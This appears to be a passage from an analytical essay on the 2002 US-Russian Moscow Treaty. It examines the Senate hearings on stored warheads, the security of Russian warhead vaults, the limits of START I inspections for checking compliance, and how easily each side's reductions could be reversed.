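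The American stockpile was also aging. The United States checked its warheads without exploding them and needed stored ones for that work. If the checks revealed a fault in one type, the Pentagon would need sound warheads to replace the faulty ones. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, gave senators the same reason. Powell added that the Pentagon wanted to keep its more modern warheads without depending entirely on a few types. The Pentagon also planned to move warheads from the retired Peacekeepers to the Minuteman III force, which it could not have done if it had to destroy every removed warhead.

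These arguments justify keeping some warheads in storage, but they do not explain why the treaty should set no limit on the number. Powell told Biden, "The treaty would allow you to have as many warheads as you want." He put the planned American total, deployed and in reserve, at around 4,600. *Senate Reviews U.S.-Russian Nuclear Reductions Treaty* (Boese, 2002) gives a consistent figure, reporting that the administration would keep up to 2,400 removed warheads ready to return to service within weeks, months or at most three years. Thousands of other warheads and components would remain as spares or at lower readiness.

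The administration had a political reason for the size of the reserve. When Biden asked what emergency might require thousands of extra warheads, Powell named none. He said that other countries had nuclear weapons, "particularly Russia", that Russia would keep them for many years, and that nobody could predict the future. This was awkward because he had just told the committee that friendship with Russia made verification unnecessary. Kerry argued that if the stored warheads were a hedge against Russia turning hostile, the treaty should also have included verification and a process for destroying warheads. A reserve on top of 1,700 warheads makes sense mainly as insurance against Russia, because no other country had anything close to even that number.

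Powell's last reason was that the two countries could take warheads apart only slowly. American warheads go to a plant near Amarillo, Texas, and he reminded Biden that it could handle only so many. He told Kerry that even if each country knew the exact number and location of the other's warheads, they could destroy them only very slowly, and large stockpiles would remain for many years. This is a good reason for a long schedule but a poor one for having no duty to destroy warheads at all, since START I had dealt with the slow work of eliminating launchers by spreading its reductions over seven years in three phases.

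Powell expected both governments to dismantle surplus warheads without a treaty requiring it, because storage cost money and there was "no incentive to keep weapons we do not need".

The committee also asked about a compromise in which each country would keep its removed warheads but store them an agreed distance from the missiles and bombers that could carry them. START I already had a similar rule, which required storage areas for bombers' nuclear weapons to be at least 100 kilometres from any base for bombers with only conventional arms. Powell answered that it was "not in the U.S. interest to limit what can be done" with such warheads. His technical reasons for keeping warheads did not require rejecting a distance rule, which would have left the spares, test samples and reserve intact and only made the reserve slower to use.

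### What Russia asked for

Accounts differ on whether Russia ever asked for warheads to be destroyed. Woolf, drawing on American and British press reports from January to April 2002, writes that Russia at first insisted on eliminating both delivery vehicles and the warheads removed from them. Russia argued that the United States could otherwise return the warheads to its missiles and exceed the limit fairly quickly.

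In his prepared statement to the committee, Powell said that, contrary to press reports, the Russians "did not propose a regime for verifiable warhead elimination during the negotiations". In written answers, he added that they had proposed no measures related to dismantlement. He acknowledged that Russian officials had at first called publicly for "irreversibility" by destroying warheads, but wrote that in the talks they asked for the elimination of launchers. Neither side showed any interest in working out the complex provisions needed to verify dismantlement or a limit on stockpiles.

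The two accounts are largely compatible. Russian officials could have demanded the destruction of warheads in public, and perhaps in general discussion, without their negotiators ever submitting a written proposal. Woolf does not say that Russia submitted a formal proposal, and Powell does not deny that Russian officials raised the subject outside the talks. Powell's statement about formal proposals is probably accurate, since he had seen the negotiating record, which reporters had not. But he also had a motive to minimise the demand, because the treaty would have been harder to defend if the United States had turned down a Russian offer to destroy warheads. His suggestion elsewhere in his answers that the Russian position was "not dissimilar" to the American one is too strong, since the two countries disagreed about launchers almost until the end.

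The Russian position also changed during the spring. In mid-March Sergei Ivanov, the defence minister, said that "for some period of time, those warheads could be stored or shelved", although the two countries would eventually have to eliminate them. Russia then tried to address the stored warheads through its proposed counting rule. If the Americans had to destroy carriers until they had no spare places on their missiles, it would not matter much how many warheads they kept in bunkers.

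For Russia, a rule on launchers was a sensible substitute for one on warheads. Satellites and START inspectors could already check launchers, but no procedure existed for checking that warheads had been dismantled. Russia was also going to lose many of its launchers for lack of money, so a rule on launchers would have constrained it less than the United States. Russia might have been less willing to accept a duty to dismantle warheads, because it would have had to open its warhead plants to some kind of inspection while it was still producing new weapons. None of the Russian officials whom Woolf cites gave that reason, but it would explain why such a prominent public demand did not become a proposal.

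Russia lost its last remaining form of protection when it gave up its counting rule in early May. After the signing, General Baluyevskiy hoped the treaty's commission might decide what would happen to the stored warheads, and several other Russian officials and analysts expected it to discuss limiting or eliminating them. The Americans soon made clear that it would not. Rumsfeld told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 25 July that the commission was not a negotiating body and that the administration was unlikely to pursue an agreement on dismantling warheads.

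### Warheads in Russian vaults

Several senators worried more that someone would steal Russia's warheads than that Russia would put them back on missiles. Lugar said he was confident in American storage but not in Russia's. About two years earlier, the Russian government had let him into one of its vaults with an American general who worked on the aid programme for securing Soviet weapons.

They arrived through a well-fortified railway station. A country road, which Lugar thought was poorly secured, led from there to the installation, and they passed four or five barriers before reaching the vault. Lugar told Powell that the warheads lay inside "like they were in coffins". A Russian general explained to him the written history of each warhead, which recorded when it was built in a factory, how it had been serviced and how long it might remain reliable. There was also an estimate of when each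 warhead might become dangerous to the surrounding area.

Those dates meant that storage could not be permanent. Nobody could dismantle the warheads at that site, so each one would eventually have to go back along the country road to the railway, and then to a plant with the technicians and money to take it apart. Lugar doubted that Russia had enough of either. A warhead would be most exposed on that journey, and the Moscow Treaty would increase the number of warheads making it.

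The other danger came from people who worked at the storage sites. In a written question, the committee quoted a report by the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies. The council had found that many of Russia's security measures dated from Soviet times and were not designed to stop "an insider who attempts unauthorized actions". Some experts thought that a warhead might be safer on its missile in a silo than in a badly guarded bunker. Powell disagreed, writing that keeping Russian warheads safely on missiles for long periods was too expensive and that the nature of the warheads ruled it out. But he conceded that the total number in Russian storage might rise over the next ten years.

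Kerry told Powell that the treaty's failure to deal with Russian stocks was "the most singular gaping hole in this treaty". The administration was then considering war with Iraq, partly from fear that nuclear material might reach terrorists, and Kerry thought it strange to sign an agreement that would leave more of that material in Russian bunkers. According to VOA's *US Lawmakers Voice Concerns Over Arms Treaty with Russia* (2002), Powell answered that the treaty had nothing to do with the problem, which the United States was handling through the Nunn-Lugar programme, and Kerry replied that it "could have had something to do with it".

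The Nunn-Lugar programme, formally Cooperative Threat Reduction, had begun about ten years earlier to help the former Soviet states secure and destroy their weapons. At Russian warhead stores it paid for fences, sensors and alarms, better staff screening, more realistic guard training and improved warhead tracking. It also paid to transport warheads to the plants where Russia dismantled them. Powell promised that this help would continue whether Russia destroyed its surplus warheads or kept them, because the United States had an interest in their security either way.

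His answer was partly right, because fences protect warheads regardless of what a treaty says. But the programme was in trouble that summer. American law required the president to certify every year that Russia was committed to certain goals, including arms control, and in 2002 the administration had said that it could not do so. Existing projects continued, but officials could not sign new contracts until Congress allowed a waiver. Lugar warned that if this happened for six months of every year, dismantling the Russian weapons covered by the treaty could take twenty years instead of ten. Congress passed a waiver that summer, but only for the rest of the fiscal year.

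Money was also short. The administration was asking for about $1 billion a year for all the programmes dealing with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in Russia. An earlier study by former senator Howard Baker and former White House counsel Lloyd Cutler had estimated that the nuclear work alone would cost about $30 billion, which Biden calculated as $3 to $4 billion a year over eight to ten years. At a summit in Canada two weeks before the hearing, the G-8 countries had agreed to raise $20 billion over ten years, half of it from the United States, but Lugar had found Europeans sceptical that their governments would pay. Powell also acknowledged in writing that the United States and Russia had not specifically discussed aid for carrying out the Moscow Treaty.

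A duty to dismantle would not have solved these problems quickly. The plants were slow, so the warheads would have stayed in the same vaults for years, and dismantling them would have left Russia with nuclear material that it also had to guard. Lugar cited the Chemical Weapons Convention as a discouraging example of what a duty to destroy could achieve without money. The convention gave Russia ten years to destroy its chemical weapons, but five years after ratifying it, he said, Russia had destroyed no more than four or five pounds out of 40,000 metric tons.

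Kerry's complaint is stronger as a criticism of the treaty's accounting, because the treaty did not require the two countries to exchange figures on how many warheads each had in storage, and where. With those figures, American officials would have known which sites to secure first and could have noticed a missing warhead more easily.

In its resolution approving the treaty, the Senate placed a reporting requirement on the United States but not on Russia. The president had to report every year on how threat-reduction aid could best help Russia carry out the reductions and keep its warheads secure and accurately counted.

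## How compliance could be checked without inspections of its own

The Moscow Treaty did not require the two countries to exchange figures on their deployed or stored warheads, and it provided for no inspections. Each government had to judge the other's compliance mainly from START I inspections, satellites and talks between officials.

### What a warhead count requires

To confirm that Russia had no more than 2,200 strategic warheads on the last day of 2012, the United States would have needed to agree with Russia on what counted, including whether a bomb in a bunker at a bomber base did. Russia would have had to declare how many warheads it had at each base and on each missile, since the country is too large to search for every warhead. Inspectors could then have chosen a few missiles at short notice, looked under the nose cones and compared what they found with the declaration. They would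 also have needed to enter storage sites, because bombers' weapons spend most of their time in bunkers, and records of the warheads in other bunkers would help to show whether those taken off missiles had stayed off.

The treaty gave neither country the right to look inside the other's missiles or bunkers. In written answers to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Powell said that the two countries had no agreement, written or unwritten, on what "strategic nuclear warheads" meant, and that Russia would set its own definition. The United States announced totals under its own counting rule, while Russia announced none.

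Even the American rule would have been hard for a Russian visitor to check. The committee asked how anyone would tell the spare warheads at bomber bases, which the United States did not count, from the other weapons stored there, which it did count. Powell replied that the United States needed a small number of spares, that this number might change during the life of the treaty, and that no other specific decisions had been made about them.

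At the hearing on 9 July 2002 he had made the final check sound simple. Each side would have its chosen number of warheads on 31 December 2012, he said, and "you will demonstrate to us on that day" that this was so. He imagined going to the other side's missile fields and submarines and seeing the promised number, though the treaty gave him no right to make such visits.

### A treaty "not constructed to be verifiable"

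Section 306 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act required Powell to report to Congress on whether the United States could verify the treaty. He concluded in his prepared statement to the committee that it was "not constructed to be verifiable" within the meaning of that section. He wrote that a treaty that met the Cold War standard was "neither required nor relevant in this case".

In March, however, Bush had called verification "the most important thing" for an agreement to address. According to Woolf, some Pentagon officials at that time wanted to make only the verification procedures legally binding and leave out the number of warheads. The treaty Bush signed two months later instead set a binding limit on warheads and included no verification procedures.

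Powell's main argument was that the United States had not needed Russia's agreement to cut its own force. He told Biden that if the Russians had said they would stay at 6,000 warheads, Bush would have answered "fine" and gone ahead. The new relationship with Russia therefore did not "depend on our ability to verify Russian reductions".

This argument about American safety is hard to fault. If 2,200 warheads were enough against a Russia with 6,000, they were enough against a Russia that promised 2,200 and kept 2,500. But Powell did not stick to the argument. When the committee asked whether the administration was relying too much on Russia's poverty, he said it was not, because the treaty legally obliged Russia to reduce. That obligation could reassure the United States only if American officials could tell whether Russia was meeting it.

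The argument also covered only the American side, since a decision by the United States that Russia's warhead numbers did not matter gave Russia no information about American warheads. Putin had asked for verifiable reductions in December 2001, and Russia had more reason than the United States to want them, because American missiles would have over a thousand empty places for warheads.

### What START I inspectors could see

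Powell answered senators' concerns about verification by pointing to START I. Under that treaty the two countries exchanged data on numbers and locations of their deployed weapons, notified each other when they moved or eliminated them, and shared telemetry, the signals a missile transmits during a test flight. Inspectors also visited bases and elimination sites. This gave each government a good count of the other's launchers.

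Article II of the Moscow Treaty kept START I in force but did not extend START's inspections to the new limit. A joint declaration that Bush and Putin signed on the same day described START's provisions as the "foundation" for confidence in further reductions. The declaration was a statement of policy, and Powell confirmed that it created no new rights. START inspectors would keep checking START's limits, and officials could draw their own conclusions about the Moscow Treaty from the results.

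The inspectors had to confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than START attributed to its type. A missile with fewer warheads also passed, so the inspectors might not learn how many it had.

The US Navy did not want Russian inspectors to see the design of its Trident warheads, so it covered them with a shield during inspections. The shield had eight spaces, one for each warhead that START attributed to the missile. Inspectors could see that there was no room for a ninth but could not tell which spaces were empty, so a missile with four warheads looked the same as one with eight. The committee asked Powell whether a country that claimed a lower number had to let inspectors confirm it. He answered that this was technically feasible but that START did not require it.

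The inspections therefore established only the maximum number of warheads on a missile, and how much that helped depended on the missile. In July 2009 Russia had 241 land-based missiles with a single warhead each, and for those a maximum of one was nearly as good as a count. It also had 224 SS-18s and SS-19s, to which START attributed 1,760 warheads. If Russia had removed half of those warheads, START inspections might not have shown it. By Woolf's figures, the attributed total for all Russian missiles was 3,289. Inspectors could help to confirm that the real number was no higher, but the Moscow Treaty's limit was more than a thousand lower.

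START could have shown that Russia was complying if Russia had made its cuts by scrapping launchers. Each destroyed silo or submarine tube lowered the START ceiling, and enough of them would have brought the ceiling for missiles below 2,200. Russian negotiators had hinted that Russia would do this, and its missiles were ageing, so Powell had some grounds for saying that START would help. But the United States planned to make much of its cut by taking warheads off missiles that stayed in service, the kind of reduction START inspections were worst at showing. The twelve Trident submarines in the American count would carry about 1,152 warheads, but a Russian inspector relying on the shields could have ruled out only a number above 2,304.

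Bombers were even harder to check. START counted a Russian bomber that could carry sixteen cruise missiles as eight warheads, so its count was not a reliable upper limit for these aircraft.

Biden described START inspections as "almost an indirect verification" of the new limit, which seems about right for Russian missiles and too generous for American ones. The committee also asked whether the United States would trust a Russian count that used the American method more than one that used START's rules. Powell did not answer, and repeated that the American reductions did not depend on Russia's.

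### The measures that the negotiators dropped

American officials knew about this weakness during the negotiations. In January 2002 they suggested more detailed exchanges of information, visits to particular sites and new kinds of inspection. Woolf describes three forms that these could have taken:

- Each country would declare how many warheads it actually had on each type of missile, and inspectors would confirm that no missile had more.
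- Inspectors would count the warheads on each missile they visited.
- Inspectors would visit storage sites and count the weapons there.

Declaring fewer warheads per missile would have required the fewest new procedures, because START already used this method. If the Navy had declared four warheads for each Trident missile and made a shield with four spaces, Russian inspectors could have confirmed the lower ceiling without seeing any more of the design. The Navy would have lost flexibility, because it could no longer have put six warheads on one missile and two on another without declaring the higher figure.

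Woolf and Powell give different reasons why none of these measures were adopted. Woolf, drawing on press reports, blames a disagreement between Russia, which wanted a formal system, and the United States, which preferred looser cooperation. Powell told the committee that the two sides had exchanged views on "a moderate set" of measures early in the talks. Once they had agreed that each could reduce in its own way, he wrote, the United States saw no immediate need for the measures, and Russia agreed that the treaty could do without them. In his prepared statement he went further, saying that the administration "did not seek any new verification measures".

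The accounts fit together if American interest faded during the spring. A common inspection system needs a common rule on what to count, and by early May the negotiators had given up on agreeing on such a rule. Russia agreed to leave inspections out after it had lost the argument over counting, so its agreement is weak evidence that it did not want them.

The joint declaration of May 2002 promised supplementary transparency measures "to be agreed". Within weeks, Powell told senators that such measures were "not needed, and will not be sought, at this time", but he left open the possibility of the two countries wanting some later.

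### The Bilateral Implementation Commission

Powell expected much of the later work to fall to the Bilateral Implementation Commission, which Article III created. He told senators that it would look for new ways to improve transparency and help deal with START's expiry, and that either country could use it to complain if the other was falling behind. The committee asked what authority the commission had to do this and why the treaty did not mention that authority. Powell answered that the commission had no special negotiating authority because it did not need any.

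A second body, the Consultative Group for Strategic Security, was to be the main forum for transparency. The foreign and defence ministers chaired it, and it covered a wide range of security matters. It first met in September 2002. Its working group on offensive weapons met in January 2005, but that November the United States proposed replacing the Consultative Group with two other groups.

The commission first met on 8 and 9 April 2004, ten months after the treaty came into force, although Article III called for at least two meetings a year. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) history of the treaty lists six meetings, all in Geneva, with two each in 2004, 2006 and 2007 and none in 2005 or after 2007. Woolf also writes that the two sides did not hold all the planned consultations. At the 2006 and 2007 meetings, officials gave each other confidential briefings on their strategic forces.

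The Congressional Research Service (2005) attributed the quiet start to the fact that neither country had finished planning the forces it would keep. That is a reasonable explanation for 2004, since the treaty had no interim limits and neither country could violate its limit before the last day of 2012. It does not explain why the commission never agreed on a way to check compliance on that day. American officials had reason to press for a method. In talks early in 2004, they had expressed concern about how Russia meant to count its reductions, because the treaty had no verification clause, which their own government had declined to add two years earlier.

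The briefings were still somewhat useful because American officials could compare Russia's stated plans with satellite pictures and START data, and ask about anything that looked odd. But the talks were confidential, so neither the public nor other governments could learn from them. To keep itself informed, the Senate had included a declaration in its resolution of ratification (reproduced with an explanation by the Acronym Institute) that called on the administration to brief senators before and after each meeting.

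### What the intelligence agencies concluded

American intelligence agencies assessed how well they could monitor the treaty, and Powell told the committee that their estimate was classified but that senators could read it. In December 2004 Jonathan Landay, a reporter for Knight Ridder, described an assessment that reflected the consensus of fifteen civilian and military agencies. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, discussed the report that month in Arms Control Wonk's *IC Can't Verify Moscow Treaty* (2004).

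The agencies expected Russia's lack of money to force it down to about 1,500 deployed warheads, well under the limit of 2,200. But they thought that in some circumstances Russia could deploy a few hundred warheads above the limit without the United States noticing. They also concluded that they could not verify Russian compliance with a high degree of certainty without START's procedures.

A few hundred warheads might escape notice. Suppose Russia had told the Americans that each of its 120 SS-19s, which could carry six warheads, now carried three, for a total of 360. If the missiles still carried six, the real total would have been 720, and with a cover like the Trident shield blocking their view, START inspectors could not have told the difference. Russia would not have broken START I either, because the treaty allowed six warheads on each SS-19.

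Lewis thought that a few hundred extra warheads would not change the strategic balance, and he was surely right. Three hundred would have put Russia about 14 per cent over the limit, and each country could already destroy the other many times over. He worried more that the United States might respond to a larger Russian force by enlarging its own, which would raise the risk of accidents for both. He thought the treaty had done little more than record what the agencies already expected.

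That forecast was less certain than it looked. In early 2010, outside estimates still put Russia's deployed force well above 2,200 warheads, and nobody outside its government could say exactly how many more it had to remove from deployment.

### The gap after START I

START I was due to expire on 5 December 2009, three years before the Moscow Treaty's deadline, so its inspections would stop before the new limit took effect. Lugar raised this on the first day of the hearings and suggested dealing with it before the Senate approved the treaty. Powell said the negotiators had not thought it pressing, because they had "some 7 years to find an answer".

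Powell also gave the committee a legal reason. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined START I after the Soviet Union broke up, so it had five parties, and a treaty between two of them could not extend it. This explains why the Moscow Treaty did not prolong START. But Powell acknowledged in another answer that the United States and Russia might later extend the verification provisions between themselves, and he did not explain why they could not have agreed to do so in 2002.

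In 2006 the two governments began to discuss what should follow START I, and in 2008 they agreed to work towards a legally binding arrangement. START I expired on schedule before they had finished. New START, which had its own inspections, came into force fourteen months later, on 5 February 2011. In between, the Moscow Treaty was the only treaty limiting the two countries' strategic warheads, and neither country had a treaty right to inspect the other's strategic forces.

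The gap did less harm than it might have because the Moscow Treaty's limit did not yet apply. Satellites could still photograph silos and submarines. American contractors and officials had also gained some knowledge of Russian weapons through the Nunn-Lugar programme, which Powell had cited in 2002 as a further source of information. Russia had no similar programme at American bases. If New START had failed in the Senate or the Duma, the two countries would have reached the Moscow Treaty's deadline with no inspections.

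### Trust and inspections

Powell thought earlier treaties had detailed verification because each country saw the other as a strategic threat, and that in 2002 they no longer did. His best evidence was Russia's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States raised the alert level of its strategic forces that day, which during the Cold War would probably have led Moscow to do the same. Instead, Russia told the Americans that it was suspending much of a strategic exercise already under way. It later agreed to a temporary halt in some START inspections at American bases on heightened alert.

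The administration did not apply this trust consistently. In 2002 it said it could not certify Russia's commitment to arms control under the Nunn-Lugar law, because Powell said he lacked the information to do so. Lugar told Bush he found it ironic to demand such certainty while announcing nuclear cuts that nobody would verify. Powell also conceded that relations with Russia were not yet comparable to those with Britain and France, the nuclear powers whose arsenals the United States does not check.

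Biden brought up earlier cuts that had also gone unverified. In 1991 and 1992 the American, Soviet and Russian presidents promised large reductions in tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges, without signing a treaty. A decade later, Biden said, the dispute was over whether Russia had a few thousand of these weapons or as many as 10,000. Powell replied in writing that the promises had quickly taken thousands of weapons out of service while the Soviet Union was falling apart, and that a formal negotiation would have been too slow. His argument is good for 1991 but weaker for 2002, when there was no such emergency and the United States had given itself ten years to make its cuts.

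The opposing view is that governments should settle inspections while they are on good terms, because a suspicious government will see a request for access as an accusation or an attempt to spy. George Allen, a Republican senator who praised the treaty, told Powell that verification was "absolutely necessary" to keep weapons from terrorists. Another reason is that Bush said the agreement should outlive both presidents, so it could not rely on their friendship to show whether each side was complying. By the end of 2004, according to Lewis, some Bush administration officials were beginning to regret how much they had trusted it.

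The United States and Russia were on good terms in 2002 but did not agree on inspections, which counts against the idea that friendship makes them easy. However, the obstacle was that the American government wanted to be free to change the loads on its missiles without declaring them, and it would have wanted this however well the two presidents got on. Russia had asked for a formal system.

START's record also suggests that inspections neither depended on hostility between the two countries nor caused much of it. When the treaty expired, the State Department found that Russia had complied with its central limits throughout, according to The Moscow Times' *US Says START Spats Didn't Include Cheating*. Some disputes remained open, but Rose Gottemoeller, the American official responsible for the issue, described them as minor and technical. The two countries had argued about them for years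 in a commission set up for the purpose, while their inspectors kept visiting each other's bases.

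## Whether the reductions were fully reversible

Critics of the Moscow Treaty argued that either country could undo its reductions whenever it chose. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearings of July 2002, Kerry complained of the treaty's "permissiveness for re-arming". Biden worried less about how low the United States was going than about its keeping the capacity to return to roughly 6,000 warheads. Russell Feingold, a Democrat from Wisconsin, thought only dismantling the weapons could make the reductions meaningful. Christopher Paine, an analyst at the Natural Resources Defense Council, called the treaty "a sham" as a binding agreement and described several ways around it in *Prepared Testimony of Christopher E. Paine* (2002).

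Together their complaints make an argument with four premises:

1. The warheads that the two countries removed stayed usable.
2. The missiles and bombers that had carried them stayed in service, with empty places.
3. Crews could put the warheads back quickly.
4. No rule stood in the way.

If all four are true, each country could return to its old force about as easily as it had left it.

### Time, cost and secrecy

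The administration replied that no reduction is irreversible. Powell told the committee in writing that American negotiators had thought "irreversibility" a flawed idea from the start "because, given time and money, any reductions can be reversed". Rumsfeld (2002) argued in *Testimony for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee regarding the Moscow Treaty* that a country can always build more nuclear weapons because the knowledge of how to build them will not disappear.

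Rumsfeld's claim that irreversible reductions do not exist is true, but it ignores the difference between storing a warhead and dismantling it. In the same statement, he said it would be "simply mindless" to destroy all the removed warheads, because the United States had no open production line and would probably need "the better part of a decade" to begin making new ones. (He told Biden the same afternoon that producing a weapon would take two to three years, then corrected himself, saying that was the time needed to prepare a nuclear test.) By that estimate, dismantling a warhead would have been close to irreversible for most of a decade. His case for storage depended on this, which is hard to reconcile with his claim.

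Reversibility is better treated as a matter of degree, measured by how long it would take to restore the old force, how much that would cost, and how far a country could get before the other side noticed. A slow, expensive and visible reversal gives the other side warning and the country's own government time to change its mind.

| How a country made the cut | Time to undo it | Cost of undoing it | Chance of undoing it in secret |
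|---|---|---|---|
| Moving bombs away from a bomber base | Days or weeks | Low | Fair |
| Taking warheads off missiles and storing them | Weeks to about three years | Moderate | Good against inspectors |
| Converting a missile submarine to conventional weapons | Probably years | High | Poor |
| Blowing up a silo | Probably years | High | Poor |
| Dismantling an American warhead | Most of a decade | Very high | Poor |

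The three-year figure is the upper limit that Boese reported in 2002 for the American reserve, and the last row uses Rumsfeld's estimate. The other entries are rough judgements based on the work involved. Russia could have replaced a dismantled warhead sooner because it was still making warheads.

Powell was right that a country could eventually undo any of these cuts. But Russia's negotiators had asked for cuts that involved blowing up silos, and the United States had insisted on being free to choose cuts it could undo within weeks to three years.

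### Whether the warheads stayed usable

The United States planned to keep most of its removed warheads in usable condition. Powell wrote that some would become spares, some would be stored and some would be destroyed, but that nobody had yet decided which.

The Peacekeepers' W87 warheads would replace older W62s on some of the Minuteman missiles, and Rumsfeld wrote that the Air Force would retire the W62s. Myers told Feingold that the older warheads would go into storage until someone decided what to do with them. Retiring warheads is a step towards dismantling them, but the treaty did not require the Pentagon to dismantle them.

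Russian warheads were less useful as a reserve than American ones. Rumsfeld told the committee that the Russians did not build their weapons to last as long and regularly took them off for inspection and repair. A Russian warhead would therefore lose its value sooner in storage unless technicians renewed it, and Lugar doubted whether Russia had enough technicians.

Biden also asked whether Russia could meet the limit without removing any warheads. In his example, Putin decided that warheads were safer from thieves on their missiles than in a bunker, and disabled an SS-18 with its ten warheads still on top. Rumsfeld thought the case unlikely, but said it would be hard to describe a disabled missile with live warheads as a deployed weapon. Powell wrote separately that neither the Moscow Treaty nor START I would require Russia to prove that it had disabled such a missile. If the crew had only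 removed a part that it could easily put back, this would have been the easiest reduction to reverse.

### The launchers that went and the launchers that stayed

The best evidence against the critics was the retirement of the fifty Peacekeepers and the withdrawal of four Trident submarines from nuclear service, which together removed about 1,100 warheads. The fifty missiles carried ten warheads each, for 500, and the four submarines carried 24 missiles each with six warheads per missile, for 576, making a total of 1,076. Powell wrote that these changes would in practice be "very difficult to reverse".

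Paine objected that the Pentagon would keep both the Peacekeeper silos and the stages of the missiles. The Navy would convert the submarines to carry up to 154 conventional cruise missiles each. Once START I expired in December 2009, no treaty would stop the Navy from putting nuclear weapons back on the submarines.

Paine was right about the law, but Powell's argument about practice was stronger, because reversing the reductions would have been slow, expensive and hard to hide. To bring back the Peacekeeper, the Air Force would have had to reassemble the missiles, reopen the silos and train crews for a weapon it had retired. It would also have had to take the W87 warheads back from the Minutemen, offsetting part of the gain. Bringing back the submarines would have meant another long stay in a shipyard. Paine expected the first conversion to cost around a billion dollars. Both jobs could have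 been seen by satellite. The Pentagon's decision to keep the silos and missile stages, however, suggests that it did not want to rule out a return.

The rest of the American cut was easier to reverse. Rumsfeld wrote that the United States would have about 3,800 deployed warheads by 2007, after the retirements and some early removals from other missiles and from bomber bases. Reaching 2,200 by the end of 2012 would then require removing about 1,600 more. Powell expected those to come off missiles and out of bomber bases, which would leave the missiles, submarines and bombers in service with room to carry them again.

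Powell also expected both countries to get rid of unneeded weapons because of their cost, which he told Biden took money away from soldiers' pay and maintenance. This is a sound general point, but he did not say how much the United States would save by giving up its reserve. When Biden asked how much it would cost to carry out the treaty, neither Rumsfeld nor Myers knew.

Spending on missiles made it cheaper for the United States to return to higher numbers than it would have been for a country that had scrapped its launchers. According to Paine, the Pentagon was rebuilding the Minuteman force for about $6 billion and would spend at least another $10.4 billion on the Trident II by 2013, including 115 more missiles. (Rumsfeld first told Feingold at a hearing that there were no plans to build more, but later said there might well be some.) Missiles and submarines are the expensive parts of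 a larger force, and the Pentagon was going to pay for both whether or not it ever put warheads back in the empty places.

### How quickly the warheads could go back

In July 2002 Biden asked whether officials wanted to be able to return to 6,000 warheads "overnight", which was not possible. Powell wrote that, given the work and resources required, neither country could immediately rebuild its forces when the treaty expired. The Pentagon had described its reserve as warheads it could return to service over weeks, months or years.

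The work of returning warheads to deployment would differ by weapon. Bombs and cruise missiles would be the quickest, because aircraft could fly them to a bomber base, where they would count as deployed under the American rule even if they were in a bunker. A submarine would have to return to its base before a crew could add warheads to its missiles. Minuteman silos are spread over large areas, so crews would have to take the warheads to each one separately under guard.

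Three things limit how far and how fast the United States could have gone.

Rumsfeld told the committee that the figure of 4,600 warheads, which Powell had given as the planned total, came from a theoretical calculation of how many warheads the missiles and bombers could hold under certain assumptions. He did not want anyone to treat it as fixed. Subtracting 2,200 deployed warheads leaves 2,400 in storage, which is also the size of the ready reserve that Boese reported.

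The Pentagon may have based its reserve of 2,400 warheads on the number of empty places on its missiles. The twelve Trident submarines in the American count had 1,152 empty places, at a capacity of eight warheads per missile. The Minuteman force had about 850, at three per missile, for a total of roughly 2,000. The two submarines in overhaul could hold another 384 warheads, which brings the total to 2,386. Rumsfeld did not list his assumptions, so the close match could be a coincidence.

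Loading speed is the hardest to estimate. If the Pentagon had returned 2,400 warheads at an even pace over the full three years, it would have added 800 a year, or about 67 a month. It could probably have gone faster. Suppose aircraft delivered 400 weapons to bomber bases in the first three months, one submarine a month came in for loading, and crews refilled one Minuteman silo every working day. Each submarine would gain 96 warheads and each silo about two.

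| Time after the decision | Deployed warheads at an even pace over three years | Deployed warheads at the faster pace |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| Three months | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| One year | 3,000 | 4,200 |
| Three years | 4,600 | 4,600 |

At the faster pace, the work would end after about 22 months, when crews reached the last silo. At two submarines a month and two silos a day, it would take about 11 months. These rates are assumptions, and a shortage of trained crews, guards or special vehicles could easily have slowed the work. But under almost any reasonable assumptions, returning the whole reserve would take at least several months and no longer than the three years the Pentagon had allowed itself.

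The stored missile warheads would have made almost no difference in a two-week crisis. Over several years of competition, however, the United States could have doubled its deployed force before most countries could design and build a new missile.

Biden feared a return to between 5,700 and 6,200 warheads, at least 1,100 more than the planned reserve would have allowed. When Powell mentioned a figure of 4,600, Biden called the news very encouraging. But the treaty set no limit on the reserve, so a later administration could have kept more warheads in it.

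The United States could have hidden such a build-up more easily from Russian inspectors than from its own citizens. The inspectors could not see past the shields the Navy put on its Trident missiles. But Congress pays for the work, and Rumsfeld told Feingold that his department could do little with nuclear weapons without asking Congress for money. Powell thought the American system was so open that Russia needed no special arrangement to follow what the Pentagon was doing. He was probably right that a programme to load 2,400 warheads would have reached the newspapers, but the loading of a few dozen extra warheads on one submarine might not have.

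### The rules that might have stopped it

START I's ceiling of 6,000 attributed warheads, which expired in December 2009, was the only treaty limit on a return to higher numbers. Powell wrote that the United States would not exceed the ceiling without first withdrawing from START, and Myers said that any temporary increase in deployed warheads would stay within it.

The promise constrained them very little. The Pentagon's theoretical maximum was 4,600 warheads, well below the START ceiling of 6,000. START already attributed eight warheads to each Trident missile in the planned force, so the Navy could have gone from four to eight on all of them without raising the START total. The Air Force also had plenty of room, because START attributed 1,200 warheads to the Minuteman silos in July 2009, when the missiles carried about 500. The ceiling would have prevented a new arms race above the old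 level, and START's elimination rules made it hard to hide new launchers, but the two countries could still have put warheads back in places that START had continued to count as filled.

The Moscow Treaty did not bar either country from reversing its reductions before the 2012 deadline. Biden asked Powell why the text set no milestones, and Powell said the administration wanted to reduce at a pace that made sense to the Pentagon. He said the reductions could follow a straight line or a staircase, and that Congress could track progress through the yearly budget. The committee then asked whether the treaty would at least forbid a country to increase its force before 2012. Powell said it would not, and that the United States had made this clear to Russia during the negotiations. Myers considered this an advantage because the United States could deploy more warheads to meet an immediate problem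 and still be at 2,200 on the last day.

A country could have reduced its force to 2,200 warheads by 2008, gone back up to 4,000 in 2010 and come down again in 2012 without breaking the Moscow Treaty.

The treaty's limit applied only on December 31, 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire, and Biden asked how binding such a treaty could be. Paine argued that it might never bind anyone, because Article I required the reductions "by December 31, 2012", while Article IV kept the treaty in force "until December 31, 2012". Citing a dictionary that defined "until" as continuing up to a particular time, he concluded that the treaty would lapse at midnight as that day began, just when the limit was to apply. He asked the committee to consult its lawyers and said he would be glad to be wrong.

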